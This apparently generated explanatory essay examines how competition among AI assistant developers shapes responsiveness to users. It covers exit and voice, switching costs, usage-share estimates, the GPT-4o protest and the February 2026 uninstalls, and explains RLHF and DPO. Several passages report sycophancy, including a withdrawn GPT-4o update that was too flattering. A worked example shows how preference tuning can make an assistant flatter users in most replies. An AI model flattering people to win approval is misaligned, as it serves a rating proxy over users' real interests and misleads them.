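# How competition among AI assistant developers affects responsiveness to users

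## What it means for an assistant to be responsive or merely replaceable

An AI assistant is a conversational system, built on a large language model, that a company offers to the public or to businesses. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text. They then train it further on judgements of which of its answers are better, which makes it more likely to give the kind of answer the judges preferred.

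Someone who dislikes one AI assistant can usually switch to another the same day. Economists generally expect companies to be more attentive when customers can leave, but it is unclear whether this holds for assistants. A developer might keep its users because it gives them what they want, because the alternatives are no better, or because it has become very good at producing answers that users rate highly.

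### Responsiveness and replaceability

Responsiveness is how much an assistant's behaviour changes when its users' preferences change. Observing it requires dated records of what users wanted and what the assistant did. Suppose users of one assistant start asking for shorter answers in March. If its answers are shorter by the summer, while those of a similar assistant whose users made no such request are the same length as before, the first assistant has probably responded. The comparison is needed because models change for many reasons unrelated to users. An assistant that always gave short answers may suit these users perfectly, but it isn't an example of responsiveness because its behaviour didn't change.

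Replaceability is how easily a user can switch from one assistant to another, whether or not either one improves. It can be tested by moving a user's ordinary work to a rival assistant and recording how much worse the results are, how many hours the user spends re-explaining things, and what stored history and settings the user loses. Economists call these losses switching costs.

Assistants may well become more responsive when users can easily replace them, which is the usual argument for competition, but an assistant can be replaceable without being responsive, or responsive without being replaceable. Two assistants that nobody has updated for a year can be perfect substitutes even though neither is responding to users' needs. An assistant that holds years of a user's conversations may adapt closely to that user and be hard to give up.

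How replaceable a model is also depends on more than its test scores. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. The posters mostly objected to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, which had been the ChatGPT default for 451 days before GPT-5 replaced it. Wu concluded that a technical successor is not necessarily an effective replacement for users. Because the sample consists of people who chose to post under a protest hashtag, it shows that some users did not see the newer model as interchangeable with the old one, but not how common that view was among ChatGPT users.

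### Three claims about competition

Much of the disagreement about competition between assistants comes down to three claims, each of which predicts something different.

1. Competition makes assistants serve users. Behaviour should follow users' wants, sooner where leaving is easier, and users should end up better off.

2. Competition only lets users move between similar products. There should be plenty of switching and little change, with rivals sharing the same faults.

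3. Competition makes developers serve a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what users want, such as thumbs-up ratings or daily use. Assistants should change quickly and the measure should climb, while users' actual interests lag behind it or suffer.

These claims could all be true of different parts of the same product. An assistant might get steadily better at programming, stay as bad as its rivals at admitting uncertainty, and become more ingratiating in conversation. The claims about service and proxies are the hardest to tell apart because both predict busy developers and users who seem satisfied. Distinguishing them requires evidence of what happens to users after they have given their approval.

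### Exit, voice and circulating customers

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of how customers discipline a declining organisation. An unhappy customer can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain in the hope of improvement, which he called voice. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, he restated his charge that economists had emphasised competition and exit while disregarding what voice could contribute.

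Users can leave with little effort, but their exit gives the developer little information. A developer that loses a hundred subscribers may not know whether they left because of the price, the tone, or too many refusals. Discussing Hirschman in *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, Klein says that exit may be too vague a signal to show a firm what to adjust. He adds that firms may even welcome the departure of their most demanding customers, who would otherwise have complained. Hirschman thought exit worked best when a firm had both alert customers, whose leaving warned it of a problem, and inert ones, whose staying gave it time and money to recover.

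His book also describes a situation in which exit doesn't alert firms to a problem. Suppose every rival has the same fault, and customers discover it only by trying each product. As they switch, each firm gains its rivals' disappointed customers about as fast as it loses its own, so sales hold steady. Meanwhile, the customers put energy into searching for a better product that they might have put into demanding one.

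Suppose three assistants, A, B and C, have 1,000 users each and share a fault. Every quarter, each loses 100 users, who divide evenly between the other two, so each also gains 100, 50 from each rival. Now suppose A fixes the fault and keeps all its users, while B and C continue as before.

| Situation | Assistant | Users at start | Leave | Arrive | Users at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keep the fault | A, B and C, each | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
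| Only A fixes it | A | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Only A fixes it | B and C, each | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 950 |

Before the fix, 300 people, a tenth of the market, switched assistants every quarter, but no developer's total number of users changed. Anyone who judged competition by the amount of switching would have called this market highly competitive. A developer that tracked cancellations separately would have noticed its 100 departures, but because 100 new users arrived in the same quarter, it could easily have attributed both to ordinary turnover. After the fix, A gains 100 users in the first quarter and each rival loses 50 net, so developers now have a signal.

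An equilibrium is a state in which no competitor gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. If the users that A would win are worth more than the repair costs, leaving the fault alone is not an equilibrium, and a developer that understands its position should fix it. If the repair costs more than those users are worth, the fault can last indefinitely even though all 3,000 people dislike it. The reward also depends on making the repair before competitors do. If B and C copy the repair after one quarter, users stop switching and A keeps its lead of 150 users over each of them. If all three make the repair at the same time, every user benefits but no developer gains users.

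Voice can break the circle sooner because a complaint identifies the fault, but somebody must have a reason to listen. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, modelled voice as an informal, continuing bargain between a firm and its customers, and showed that it is more likely in concentrated markets, where a few firms hold most of the business. They tested the model on tweets to major US airlines. If their result carries over to assistants, having few developers would weaken exit and strengthen voice, though subtly bad advice is much harder to complain about than a late flight.

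The protest over GPT-4o is a documented case of voice in this market. OpenAI made GPT-5 the ChatGPT default on 6–7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Petitions and testimonials followed within hours, and within days the company restored the old model as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days, which came from only 381 accounts. About 13% described a practical dependence on the model, such as a creative business built around its behavior, and about 27% described a personal attachment to it. Lai argues that the forced removal of choice turned these private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights, but cautions that the data show only associations, not cause.

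The protest won users about six more months of GPT-4o. Wu records that OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with roughly two weeks' notice. The protest combined voice with a warning that users might leave, since one of the posts that Lai reproduces reads "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini."

Other users have had less success in making themselves heard. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) includes accounts from some users of AI companions (chatbots designed for friendship or romance) who reported harmful experiences to the companies and were deflected, blamed or ignored. Those less attached to their platform saw switching as an option, especially if they could take their conversation history or their companion's specifications with them. Complaining had not worked for these people, and how useful it would be to leave depended on what they would lose by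 switching.

### What users approve of and what is good for them

If assistant A in the earlier example had started to flatter its users instead of repairing a fault, and they had enjoyed it enough to stay, the table comparing the three assistants would be the same. Counts of users measure preference, here meaning what people choose or approve of at the moment, but not welfare, meaning how well off they actually are. A student who asks for a finished essay and gets a good one has got what they preferred, but may have learned nothing.

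GPT-4o shows how awkward the distinction becomes in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the model, then withdrew it because the replies were too flattering or agreeable. Wu reports that the company later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o among the safety improvements in GPT-5. Many of the protesters wanted the older model back because they felt close to it. Their clear preference therefore conflicted, at least in part, with the developer's stated view of their welfare.

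OpenAI may still have been wrong, since a company retiring a product has an interest in describing its shortcomings. People who had tuned their work to GPT-4o lost something valuable, whatever one thinks about emotional reliance, and some of those who found comfort in it may have been better off for having it. OpenAI restored the model in August 2025 in response to vocal users' preferences, but posts on X cannot show whether this improved those users' lives.

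Answering it would take later evidence, such as whether the advice worked, whether the user's health, work or friendships improved, and whether the user, looking back with fuller information, would still endorse the choice. This evidence is slow and expensive to collect, and people disagree about what should count. A rating is cheaper and arrives in seconds, which is a large part of why a developer that sincerely wants to help its users is tempted to rely on a proxy.

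### What a user can find out

What users prefer differs most from what benefits them when they cannot tell what they are getting. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge by inspection before purchase, from experience qualities, which the buyer can judge only through use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot judge even after use. Economists often apply these categories to whole goods, but *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) proposed applying search and experience to individual attributes, which suits an assistant because its attributes are of different kinds.

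An assistant's monthly price is a search attribute because anyone can read it before subscribing. Whether the programs it writes will run is an experience attribute, which a user discovers within minutes. The soundness of its medical advice is often a credence attribute, which a user may be unable to judge even after following the advice. If a user's sore throat clears up, the advice may have been good, or the user may have recovered without it. A single answer can have both experience and credence attributes, since a program that runs may contain a security hole that its owner never discovers.

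Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain why satisfied customers are weak evidence in such cases. A motorist whose car runs again knows the problem is gone, but he cannot tell whether he needed the new engine or only a small adjustment, or in some cases whether the mechanic fitted the part on the bill. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This is consistent with informed patients avoiding unnecessary surgery, though doctors' families may differ from other people in other ways.

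Billing is a close parallel. Businesses that build on language models commonly pay by the token, and they cannot easily verify the count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) classes paid language-model services as a credence market and argues that providers have the opportunity and a significant financial incentive to overcharge. The argument does not require that any provider has actually done so.

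Markets can sometimes keep experts honest. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers commit to prices that remove the gain from fraud if customers are alike, it is efficient for the same seller to diagnose and repair, and either customers can verify what the seller supplied or the law makes the seller liable for an inadequate job.

Assistants don't fit this description well. Their users want very different things, and users can get a second opinion by asking a rival assistant, which protects them unless the rival makes the same mistake. Users can't always verify even basic facts about the assistant they are using. Wu notes that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. Prospective adopters know even less about the values a model has absorbed in training,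 which *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) describes as not visible from outside.

If the fault that A, B and C share lies in a credence attribute, users can't detect it even after using the assistant, so nobody leaves because of it. The table would then show no switchers instead of 300, and a developer that fixed the fault would not gain the 100 users. Users can't complain about the fault either, unless a researcher or journalist finds it and tells people.

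Even a perfectly informed user may have no reason to object when an assistant harms someone else. Such harm is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the transaction. If an assistant helps a user forge an invoice and a shopkeeper pays it, the developer keeps a satisfied customer, and the shopkeeper has no subscription to cancel in protest.

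## How users choose, combine and leave assistants

ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users fell below half for the first time in March 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app and web use, counts unique users across an assistant's mobile app and website. Its estimates for the end of May were 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and about 10.3% for Claude (Fortune, 2026). Many people are evidently willing to try assistants other than the market leader, but they aren't necessarily leaving ChatGPT, because its share can fall even if it keeps all its users.

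### Losing share and losing users

ABP Live's *Claude, Gemini And Grok Are Eating Into ChatGPT's Lead* lists the monthly user counts behind these shares: over 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and about 245 million for Claude. Dividing each count by its share gives about 2.4 billion, and the shares of all assistants seem to add up to roughly 100%, so someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is probably counted once for each. When someone who used only ChatGPT starts using Gemini too, ChatGPT's share therefore falls even though it hasn't lost a user.

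Growth in the whole market can have the same effect. Apptopia, another firm that estimates app use, estimates how many people open an assistant's mobile app on a given day. Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, used its US figures to compare January 2025 with January 2026. ChatGPT's share fell by about a third, from 69.1% to 45.3%, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.1% and that of Grok, xAI's assistant, from 1.6% to 15.2%. The market grew by 152%. If that growth rate applies to the same daily users, then for every 100 at the start there were 252 a year later, and ChatGPT's part of that total rose from 69 to 114, an increase of about 65%.

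By the end of that year, ChatGPT had also begun to lose users. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (March 2026) reported that daily US use of the app had fallen for four months in a row, and *Gen AI Chatbots* (April 2026) put its March share at 38.7%. In June its daily US users fell by 1.7%, but its share rose for the first time in eleven months because its rivals did worse.

Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of US adults said they ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 6% Claude. Sensor Tower and Apptopia report shares of a market, whereas Pew's survey reports the share of all adults who use each chatbot, so its percentages can add up to more than 100.

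| Estimate | Who counts as a user | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower, May 2026 | Anyone using the app or website | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Apptopia, March 2026 | Americans opening the mobile app that day | 38.7% | about 25% | 10% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults who say they ever use it | 44% | 24% | 6% |

Other measures differ more widely. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT at around 79% and Claude at under 1%. Even one firm's estimates can vary between editions, so small monthly changes are weak evidence of real shifts in use. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (January 2026) gave ChatGPT about 35% of daily US use, a month before the firm published the 45.3% figure.

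The larger changes in share are harder to dismiss. In Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (September 2026), Claude's share of daily US use rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 16.6% in July 2026, then slipped to 14.4% in August, when its daily users were 12.4% below their June peak. Meta AI had 17.7% in August, just ahead of Gemini's 17.2%. Gemini had about 25% in the spring, but part of its fall occurred because Apptopia only began including Meta AI in the summer, which reduced every other app's share.

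Microsoft's consumer Copilot app shows how quickly an assistant can lose its users. It had held about 10% of daily US use for three months up to March 2026, and its heaviest users spent 154 minutes a day in it, more than the heaviest users of any other app Apptopia tracked. By July it had lost 84% of its daily US users, falling from 1.1 million to 181,000. Microsoft merged the app with its business version in August.

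Churn, the share of users who stop using an app over some period, measures leaving more directly. Apptopia put it at 25% for ChatGPT in February 2026 and 36% for both Claude and Grok. Claude's had been 55% the previous August, the highest of any app in the comparison. Meta AI's reached 53% in August 2026. The briefs don't state the period, so these figures are better for ranking apps than for estimating how long users stay. Heavy users are much less likely to leave. Among Claude's heaviest users, churn was 12% in March.

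### Adding an assistant instead of replacing one

Many people who try a second assistant keep using the first, which economists call multi-homing. Kantrowitz reports that the share of chatbot users who used more than one app rose from 5% in late 2023 to 20% two years later. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (July 2026) gives a lower figure of 14% for US users in the second quarter of 2026, with 11% using two apps and 3% using three or more.

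The use of several assistants probably didn't decline between the two counts. Apptopia's higher figure included anyone who had opened a second app once, while the lower one required at least five openings in a month. About one person in seven therefore uses several assistants regularly, and more have tried doing so. These counts also leave out people who use one assistant on their phone and another in a browser at work.

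Apptopia also compared how much time users of one assistant spent in its app during the 30 days before and after they downloaded another. It looked at four pairs: ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, Claude users who downloaded ChatGPT, and Grok users who downloaded each of those. Time in the old app rose in three of the four pairs. It fell only among ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, by 13.5%.

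This finding may be less reassuring for incumbents than it looks, because it is based on average time per daily active user, which excludes anyone who has stopped opening the app. If the least interested users quit, the average for those who remain goes up. People may also download a second assistant at a time when they have more work for both. A comparison with similar users who did not download a second assistant would help separate these explanations.

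Cohen and colleagues go further, concluding from model launches that the picture of a zero-sum "AI war" appears to be wrong. Every major launch they tracked coincided with growth in the total market and showed little sign of taking users from rivals. When OpenAI released a model, for example, Claude's user base grew too. But the market more than doubled in a year, so most assistants would have grown after most dates even without a launch. A launch could also take users that a rival would otherwise have gained, without shrinking the rival's user base.

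### How software builders switch models

Companies and individuals who build software on language models can often switch models more easily than people who chat with an assistant. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied these builders through OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one standard connection. He collected daily token use for 249 models between 11 January and 11 April 2025, and examined the releases of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

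He first finds that customers adopt better models quickly. Use of each new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks. This was true even of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google had not previously been known for frontier models.

The second is that new models differ in where their customers come from. As use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clearly fell, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama showed no obvious change. Neither Gemini release coincided with an obvious fall in use of any of the models Fradkin chose for comparison. He interprets a fall in use of an existing model as substitution, and growth without such a fall as an expansion of the market.

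Economists summarise substitution with a diversion ratio, the fraction of a new product's sales that an existing product loses because of it. Suppose a new model reaches 100 billion tokens a day, its predecessor falls by 60 billion, and a rival stays level at 200 billion but would have grown to 230 billion without the new model. Then 60% of the new model's use came from its predecessor, 30% came from the rival, and 10% is new demand. Comparing use before and after the launch would miss the rival's lost growth and put new demand at 40%.

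The example matters here because OpenRouter's traffic rose from around 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day during Fradkin's three months, so level usage could hide a good deal of substitution. His interpretation also assumes that nothing else of similar size happened at the time of a release, and that the release did not draw people to OpenRouter or away from it. If a company that had been buying directly from OpenAI joined OpenRouter to try Gemini, its usage would look like new demand, although OpenAI had lost a customer. Fradkin says these assumptions need checking for each release and presents his results as descriptive.

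Third, he found that multi-homing was common. He examined two programming apps, Cline and Roo Code, and two apps for chatting with fictional characters, SillyTavern and Shapes Inc. Each ran on a mixture of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular in both programming apps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. Because the data describe whole apps, they can't show whether individuals switched between models or whether different people each stuck with a different one.

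Claude led even though Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper and scored higher on a programming test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens, against $1.25 for Gemini, and scored 60.4% without its extended reasoning mode, against Gemini's 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that customers may have valued something the test didn't measure, or that they stayed because of the brand or because their tools worked better with Claude. The first explanation would support the view that competition serves users, while the others would allow a developer to keep customers without having the better model. Limits on the free version of Gemini also held back its use.

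Most OpenRouter customers build or use programming tools and character apps, and Fradkin's data exclude the ordinary ChatGPT app. These customers are probably better informed than most users and can switch models more easily. If even they stay with a more expensive model for reasons that are hard to identify, a typical subscriber's reasons for staying are probably no easier to identify.

More recent figures show how far this group can shift between models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) tracked the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter. Developers of closed models keep the weights, the numbers learned in training, private. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, and several Chinese developers now publish strong ones.

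| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four developers (trillion tokens) | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In the first half of 2026, the four developers' share of tokens fell by almost two-thirds, while use of their models nearly tripled. Most of the shift was towards open-weight models, though the traffic outside the four also includes closed models from other companies. Token share is also a poor guide to spending. Taboga cites an earlier study that found average prices per million tokens in mid-2025 of $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. If those prices had still held in July 2026, and all the other traffic had been at the open-model price, the four developers would have received about 70% of the spending with 23% of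 the tokens.

### What it costs to leave

A user has reason to switch when the expected benefit outweighs the effort of moving. Suppose moving means eight hours of re-explaining projects and rebuilding settings, and the new assistant saves an hour a month. The user recovers that time after eight months, but only if the old assistant hasn't caught up by then. Apptopia's analyst Adam Blacker thinks competitors do catch up quickly, and gives this as a reason most people use just one assistant. Fast imitation can therefore keep users from switching, even when they can see that a rival is ahead.

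**History and memory.** Taboga notes that a user's chat history, and the personalisation built on it, do not travel easily between developers.

Import tools reduce the time needed to switch. Anthropic released one for Claude shortly before or during the events of February 2026, and Fortune (March 2026) found users posting their own guides to deleting ChatGPT accounts and moving to Claude. In the example above, a tool that cut the eight hours to two would make the move worthwhile after two months. Such a tool would also make it easier to switch back, or to keep the same information in two assistants.

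Import tools bring in customers, so developers have much more reason to build them than to make exporting easy. A file of facts about the user also can't carry over everything. Some protesters in Lai's study depended on GPT-4o for their work, and no import tool could have reproduced its behaviour in a competitor's product.

**Integrations.** A company may have connected an assistant to its code, databases and internal software, each with its own passwords and permissions. Taboga adds collections of prompts, and tests the company has adjusted to one model's behavior. With a marketplace such as OpenRouter, the company doesn't have to rewrite the connection to each model, but it still has to check that its prompts work with the new one.

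Large savings can outweigh these costs. Taboga reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Switching also requires the new supplier to have enough capacity for new users. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity, and the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers.

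**Defaults and bundling.** Google builds Gemini into Android phones and its search engine, so the assistant reaches people who never chose one. Apptopia sees this as an advantage that could limit every other assistant's growth. Switching away from a default may take only a minute, but users first have to think of doing it.

Defaults may bring in people who don't care much about the product. Users can also be valuable to Google without paying separately for Gemini. Cohen and colleagues describe a strategy in which Google earns almost no direct revenue from the assistant and subsidises it from its other businesses. Google may therefore lose little subscription revenue when a user leaves Gemini, though it could still care about losing that person's searches and attention.

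**Company contracts.** Many people use whichever assistant their employer provides. Fortune reported that JPMorgan removed Claude for its Hong Kong staff in June 2026, so those employees lost access whether or not they liked it. Employers also consider things that individual users rarely do. Banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier that documents how it handles data, allows audits and accepts legal liability. Taboga lists all of these requirements as obstacles to open-weight models.

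The business market differs from the consumer one. Fortune (February 2026) cites a survey that put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at about 20%, at a time when few consumers used Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Competition for business contracts makes developers attentive to the people who sign them. An employee who finds the assistant condescending has to persuade the employer before the developer risks losing anything.

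### The uninstalls of February 2026

On Friday 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its contract with the US Department of Defense. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Anthropic had refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. According to Axios, the department had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's. Calls to cancel ChatGPT spread on Reddit, X and Instagram.

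Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published Sensor Tower's estimates for the following days. US uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher on Saturday than on Friday, and from Saturday to Tuesday they averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days. One-star reviews rose by 775% on Saturday, then doubled on Sunday. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart that Saturday, and on Monday its US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

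Lee reports large percentage increases but not the number of uninstalls, so we can't calculate how many people left. If one user in 4,000 normally deletes the app each day, four times as many would be one in 1,000. The number of Americans using ChatGPT's app fell by 13% from Friday to Saturday, but at the end of the weekend it was only 2% lower than a week earlier, which suggests that much of Saturday's fall was the usual weekend lull. Website visits fell more, by 17% from the previous week.

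Later uninstall figures also need adjusting for the size of the user base. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* reports that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. ChatGPT's monthly users were still increasing, by 78% in April. If that is also a comparison with the previous year, uninstalls per user were about 30% higher in April than a year earlier, which is still substantial but far smaller than the 132% rise in total uninstalls.

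One of two competing explanations for Claude's surge is that users rewarded Anthropic for its values. *Pathways to AGI* takes the surge as a sign that the fit between Anthropic's mission and its market "may be more real" than critics had assumed. The timing supports this explanation, and so does a comparison with Gemini, whose developer had no part in the dispute. People who only wanted to leave ChatGPT could have gone to either assistant, but Gemini's US downloads rose by 9% around that time, while Claude's rose by 37% on Friday and a further 51% on Saturday.

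In the other account, Claude had improved and was better advertised. It ranked 124th in Apple's US chart on 28 January and had been climbing for weeks before the dispute peaked. In early February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%* cites estimates that Claude's daily users rose by 11% afterwards, against 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Gemini. Claude's churn had been falling since August. Apptopia concluded in March that Claude's success was largely due to product improvements and advertising campaigns, and not necessarily to support for Anthropic's stand against the government.

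Apptopia reached that conclusion before the biggest jump, in March, when Claude's daily US users rose by 167%. Apptopia's head of research called the rise "a step function, not a trend line". Steady improvement alone doesn't explain such a sudden change well. Publicity may account for much of it, since only 6% of American adults said in late February that they ever used Claude. Someone might have first heard of Claude in a news story about the Pentagon, tried it and found it useful. That person would have joined because of the dispute, but would not necessarily care about autonomous weapons.

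Data on paying customers don't show what first drew people to Claude. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* places the steepest rise in new subscribers between late January and the end of February, a period that includes the advertisements, new products and the dispute. By June the number of consumers paying for Claude was 75% higher than in January, according to card data covering 28 million Americans reported in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

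The Pentagon agreement is the most plausible cause of the sudden uninstalls, while product quality and advertising explain more of Claude's rise before that weekend. To learn how many newcomers acted on principle, a researcher would have to ask people who deleted ChatGPT that weekend why they did, and check how many had reinstalled it a few months later.

Either way, these users were reacting to a decision by the company, while ChatGPT's answers stayed much the same from Friday to Saturday. The episode is good evidence that users can leave quickly and in noticeable numbers when they have a reason, but we can't infer much from it about whether they would leave over an assistant's bad advice, which rarely makes the news.

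### What a developer learns when someone leaves

OpenAI could easily tell why uninstalls rose on 28 February because thousands of people were explaining it in reviews and on social media. In Hirschman's terms, the company learned from voice (the public complaints) what it could not have learned from exit (the uninstalls) alone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy", Futurism reports.

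Ordinary departures come with much less explanation. A developer can see when a user stopped using an account and perhaps what they last used it for. The user may have finished a course, lost the job that required the assistant, or moved to a rival that was cheaper, more accurate or more flattering. If users who leave are replaced by users from rivals with the same fault, as in Hirschman's account of circulating customers, the developer can't detect the problem even from its total number of users.

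The behavior of people who use several assistants is even harder to interpret. A programmer who moves her coding to Claude but keeps asking ChatGPT for recipes still counts as a daily user of ChatGPT, even though OpenAI has lost her most demanding work. OpenAI might notice that she no longer asks about code, but that could just as well be because she changed jobs.

Bad reviews don't necessarily show which assistants people are about to leave. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) compared app-store reviews of several assistants. Claude had the highest proportion of negative reviews, 47.7%, and averaged 3.19 stars. Microsoft Copilot had the most positive reviews and the highest average, 3.99 stars. Yet in 2026 Claude gained American users fastest for much of the year, and Copilot lost most of its daily users within four months. People who write reviews are unlikely to be typical users,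 and people who plan to keep using an assistant have more reason to complain about it than people who have already left.

A developer can ask departing users why they left, but many won't reply, and those who do may not remember a particular bad answer from three weeks earlier. It can also change the assistant for a random half of its users and see whether fewer of them leave than in the other half, though this takes time and has to be repeated for every change. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down, unlike a cancellation, is linked to a specific answer.

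## How preference-based fine-tuning works and whose preferences it uses

The standard way to train an assistant on judgements of its answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three phases. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the pretrained model to imitate examples of good answers. It then collects judgements of which of two answers is better and fits a reward model to them. Finally, it trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

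### From comparisons to scores

To collect the judgements, the developer has the fine-tuned model write two answers to the same prompt and asks a judge to pick one. Picking the better answer is often easier than writing a good one, but each comparison records only which answer won, and leaves out how much better it was. The reward model has to infer a score, r, for each answer from many such wins and losses. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

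P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts one answer's lead in score over another, x, into the probability that it is preferred. Two answers with equal scores are each preferred half the time. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%, so each further point adds less. If 60% of judges prefer one answer, its lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Arena, the public ranking of models, fits the same formula to its users' votes.

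The reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each judgement, its error is −ln(P), where P is the probability it assigned to the judge's actual choice. The error is 0.51 if it scored the chosen answer 0.405 higher than the rejected one, and 0.92 if it scored the rejected answer higher by the same amount. Training reduces the average error, and afterwards the reward model can score answers that nobody has judged. Only differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the predictions unchanged.

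### Raising the score without drifting too far

In the last phase, the developer trains the assistant to maximise:

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is calculated by dividing each answer's probability under the trained assistant by its probability under the starting model, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results over the answers the trained assistant gives. An unchanged assistant has a divergence of zero. One that always gives an answer the starting model gave half the time has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1, the penalty for that change is 0.069, so the change is worth making only if it raises the average reward by more than that.

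Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those the judges saw, so an assistant whose answers differ too much from those could earn high scores for bad answers. The penalty also keeps the answers varied. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without it, the assistant would score best by always giving the single highest-scoring answer.

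With the penalty, the optimal probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), so a smaller β makes a given difference in reward change the probabilities more. Developers usually approach this optimum by reinforcement learning, in which the assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The process is often unstable and requires running several large models together.

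Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for the optimum to express the reward in terms of the assistant's own probabilities:

r(answer) = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. The developer can therefore put the assistant's own probabilities into the formula and train the assistant directly on the judges' choices. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the assistant ranks the pair in the wrong order.

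"Direct Preference Optimization" reports that, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation (DPO) matched or improved on the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO is simpler to run but depends just as much on whoever compares the responses. Given the same comparisons and unlimited data, it has the same optimum as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

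### How a modest majority settles most behaviour

Suppose a user shares a poem, and the starting model is equally likely to give a blunt reply or a flattering one, but 60% of judges prefer the flattering one. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that, at the optimum for two answers, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by p^(1/β), where p is the share of judges who prefer it.

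At β = 1, the exponent is 1, so the assistant flatters 60% of the time, matching the judges' split. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 10. Since 0.6 to the tenth power is about 58 times 0.4 to the tenth power, the assistant gives about 58 flattering replies for every blunt one, which means 98% of its replies are flattering. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the 98% figure is closer to normal practice.

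| Judges who prefer the flattering reply | Flattering replies at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
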